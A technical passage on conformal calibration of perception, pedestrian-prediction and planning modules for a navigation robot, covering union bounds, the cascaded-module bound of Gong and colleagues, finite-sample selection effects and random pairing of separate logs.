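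The large margin left the robot only about 0.4 m of free space in passages about 1.8 m wide. Fine-tuning the detector helped, but it used rooms that were also needed for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin was 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%.

A worst-position score makes perception a much better candidate for a union bound, because perception's miss rate no longer depends on how the other components steer the robot. But the method assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot knows its own position. Obstacles must stand still because an engineer has to examine the same scene from many positions, such as 2,000 in a room of chairs, and a pedestrian can't be expected to repeat the same walk for each one.

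### Predictors that receive perceived tracks

Separate calibration also requires that each component be calibrated on the kind of input it will receive in use, whether the results are combined by a union bound or any other method. For example, the pedestrian team may calibrate its predictor on tracks from overhead cameras, while the robot feeds it tracks from its own sensors. Write Y for the true past track, Ŷ for the perceived track, g for the predictor and Z for the pedestrian's true future position. The team has bounded the distance between g(Y) and Z, but the planner needs a bound on the distance between g(Ŷ) and Z. The calibrated radius doesn't provide that bound, and adding its miss rate to those of the other components doesn't supply it either.

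Prediction errors can be much larger on imperfect tracks than on clean ones. Liu and colleagues report that on simulated first-person versions of standard pedestrian data, the average error of the best of 20 predicted paths was 0.67 m, compared with about 0.20 m for clean tracks. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent predictors trained on carefully cleaned driving data. Their accuracy held up fairly well under typical sensor noise. But when other vehicles reported objects by radio and had errors in their own position estimates, prediction errors grew by a factor of up to six.

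Smoothing the noisy tracks with a Kalman filter still left errors up to four times as large. Retraining on noisy data kept errors to at most 1.2 times as large for noise levels in the training data and 1.5 times for higher levels. Retraining can therefore shrink the radius considerably, but the radius still has to be calibrated on perceived tracks.

The direct remedy is to run the frozen perception model on recorded sensor data, feed its tracks to the predictor, and compare the predictions with the true future positions. This requires joint data for perception and prediction, but the dynamics data can stay separate.

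### Two modules with separate data

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, bound the error of such a chain without joint data. By the triangle inequality,

‖g(Ŷ) − Z‖ ≤ ‖g(Ŷ) − g(Y)‖ + ‖g(Y) − Z‖.

The first term on the right, U, is the distance the prediction moves when the perceived track replaces the true one. The perception team can compute U from its own recordings by running the predictor on both tracks, without knowing where the pedestrian went next. The second term, W, is the predictor's error on true tracks, which the pedestrian team already measures.

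Let Q₁₋ₐ(U) be the value that U exceeds with probability at most a. Then, however U and W depend on each other,

Q₁₋α(U + W) ≤ min over a of [Q₁₋ₐ(U) + Q₁₋₍α₋ₐ₎(W)], with a between 0 and α.

U exceeds its limit with probability at most a and W exceeds its limit with probability at most α − a, so by the union bound their sum exceeds the sum of the limits with probability at most α. Minimizing over a gives the division of α with the smallest bound.

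The method allows the teams to work separately, but it requires the true tracks in both data sets to follow the distribution that the robot will encounter. Even clean footage would give an invalid W if people walk differently when a robot is present. If the perception model changes, the teams have to recompute only U. A new predictor changes both terms, but the teams can run it on their existing recordings if people's behaviour and the robot's views stay the same.

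A single bound for all situations can be very wide, so Gong and colleagues also propose a clustered version.

1. Group the examples in each data set by their values of Y.
2. Match each group in the perception data to the group in the prediction data with the nearest centre.
3. For a new example, find the group nearest to the perceived Ŷ and use the quantiles of U and W from the matched groups.

They tested both versions on Matterport3D, a collection of indoor images. One model estimated depth from colour images, and a second used the depth maps to predict the overlap ratio between two views. The table gives observed coverage, with the average interval width in brackets. The first row uses a form of conformal prediction that corrects for the shift in the second model's inputs but ignores the first model's effect on the final error.

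| Method | Target 50% | Target 70% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model only | 5.2% (0.11) | 6.5% (0.13) | 27.5% (0.33) |
| Separate data, one bound | 71.3% (0.78) | 96.5% (1.21) | 99.6% (1.50) |
| Separate data, clustered | 61.8% (0.68) | 77.8% (0.87) | 90.8% (1.22) |
| Joint data | 52.8% (0.54) | 71.4% (0.79) | 90.9% (1.14) |

Calibrating only the second model failed badly. The separate-data bound was safe, but at the 90% target it was about 32% wider than the joint-data bound. Even the joint-data intervals gave little information at that target, because they averaged 1.14 wide and an overlap ratio lies between 0 and 1. The experiment is therefore convincing about the need to account for the first model, but less so about how useful the bounds are.

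### Whether the guarantee holds for a finite sample

The inequality above concerns exact quantiles, while Gong and colleagues estimate theirs from recordings. This is not a problem if the engineer fixes the division of α in advance, because the result is then an ordinary union bound over two conformal limits.

Gong and colleagues instead choose the division that minimises the bound on the calibration data, which causes the same selection problem as tuning the shares of α on those data. Suppose there are 59 recordings of each error and α = 0.05. To keep both limits finite, the engineer can give one error a miss rate of 1/60 and the other 2/60, choosing the order that gives the smaller sum of limits. If both errors are uniform over the same range starting at zero and their misses never coincide, the probability that at least one misses is 5.8%, so the proof no longer gives 5%. The bound on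 U + W may still hold, because the sum can stay below the threshold even when one error exceeds its own limit.

The problem is well known for conformal sets in general. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) notes that the smallest of several valid sets need not be valid. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) quotes a bound on the loss of coverage, which is about 7.5 percentage points for the narrowest of 24 intervals calibrated on the same 500 independent examples. With 500 recordings of each error and α = 0.05, there are also 24 ways to divide α, so this figure roughly indicates the worst case, although the bound doesn't cover two separate data sets.

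In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the single bound's coverage always exceeded its target, so its conservatism seems to outweigh any coverage lost through the selection. Liang and colleagues avoid separate tuning data by including the new example in the selection. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on the stability of the selection. Both methods were designed for choosing among conformal sets, so they would need adapting to two data sets.

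The clustered version has a weaker basis. Gong and colleagues aimed for about ten examples per cluster, but at a 90% target, with matched clusters of equal size, their formula needs at least 19 examples of each error to give a finite interval. Most intervals should have been infinite, yet the average width was finite, so the experiments probably used ordinary sample quantiles without the conformal correction. The calibration clusters are based on true values of Y, but a new example is assigned to a cluster by its perceived value, so calibration and new examples are not exchangeable within a cluster. Gong and colleagues also found that too many clusters could push coverage below the target.

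### Pairing separate logs at random

An engineer with three separate logs could also build artificial joint episodes by drawing one run at random from each log. This keeps any dependence over time within a component, but it makes the components independent of one another, even if those on the real robot are not.

For a maximum score, this does little harm. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the components' miss rates at the calibrated threshold. With unlimited data and α = 0.05, the paired episodes give

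(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 0.95.

On the real robot, the probability of at least one miss is at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃. This sum is largest at the Šidák level, where it is 5.09%, and for any number of components it stays below −ln 0.95, or about 5.13%. But the radii are hardly smaller than with a Bonferroni split. If the real components tend to miss together, the paired data don't contain that pattern, so it can't lower the threshold.

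Random pairing can still help when recordings are scarce. Suppose each log has n runs, the engineer uses every run once, and the threshold is the score at rank k. Then the probability of a miss on the real robot is at most

1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n,

however the components depend on one another. The proof has three steps.

1. Let G be the probability that a new randomly paired episode stays within the threshold. Without ties, G is distributed like the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1.
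2. G is the product of the terms 1 − pⱼ. Since pⱼ ≤ −ln(1 − pⱼ), the sum of the miss rates is at most −ln G.
3. The mean of −ln G over the calibration data is 1/k + … + 1/n, and the union bound limits the real probability of a miss to the mean sum of the miss rates.

With n = k = 20, the bound is exactly 5%, so 20 runs per log are enough for a finite threshold, whereas a Bonferroni split across three components needs 59. The threshold is the largest of all the scaled errors in the three logs, so it will vary a lot from one set of recordings to another. Poor scales can also make some radii very large. Forming all 8,000 combinations of one run from each log adds no new recordings, and the proof doesn't cover the use of these combinations.

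For a margin score, random pairing can set the threshold too low. Suppose the score is the sum of three absolute standard normal errors. Randomly paired data give the 95% threshold for independent errors, which is 4.27. If the real errors are identical, the sum exceeds 4.27 about 15% of the time, whenever each error exceeds about 1.42. A new set of randomly paired episodes would still show 95% coverage, because the pairing removes the dependence that causes the failure.
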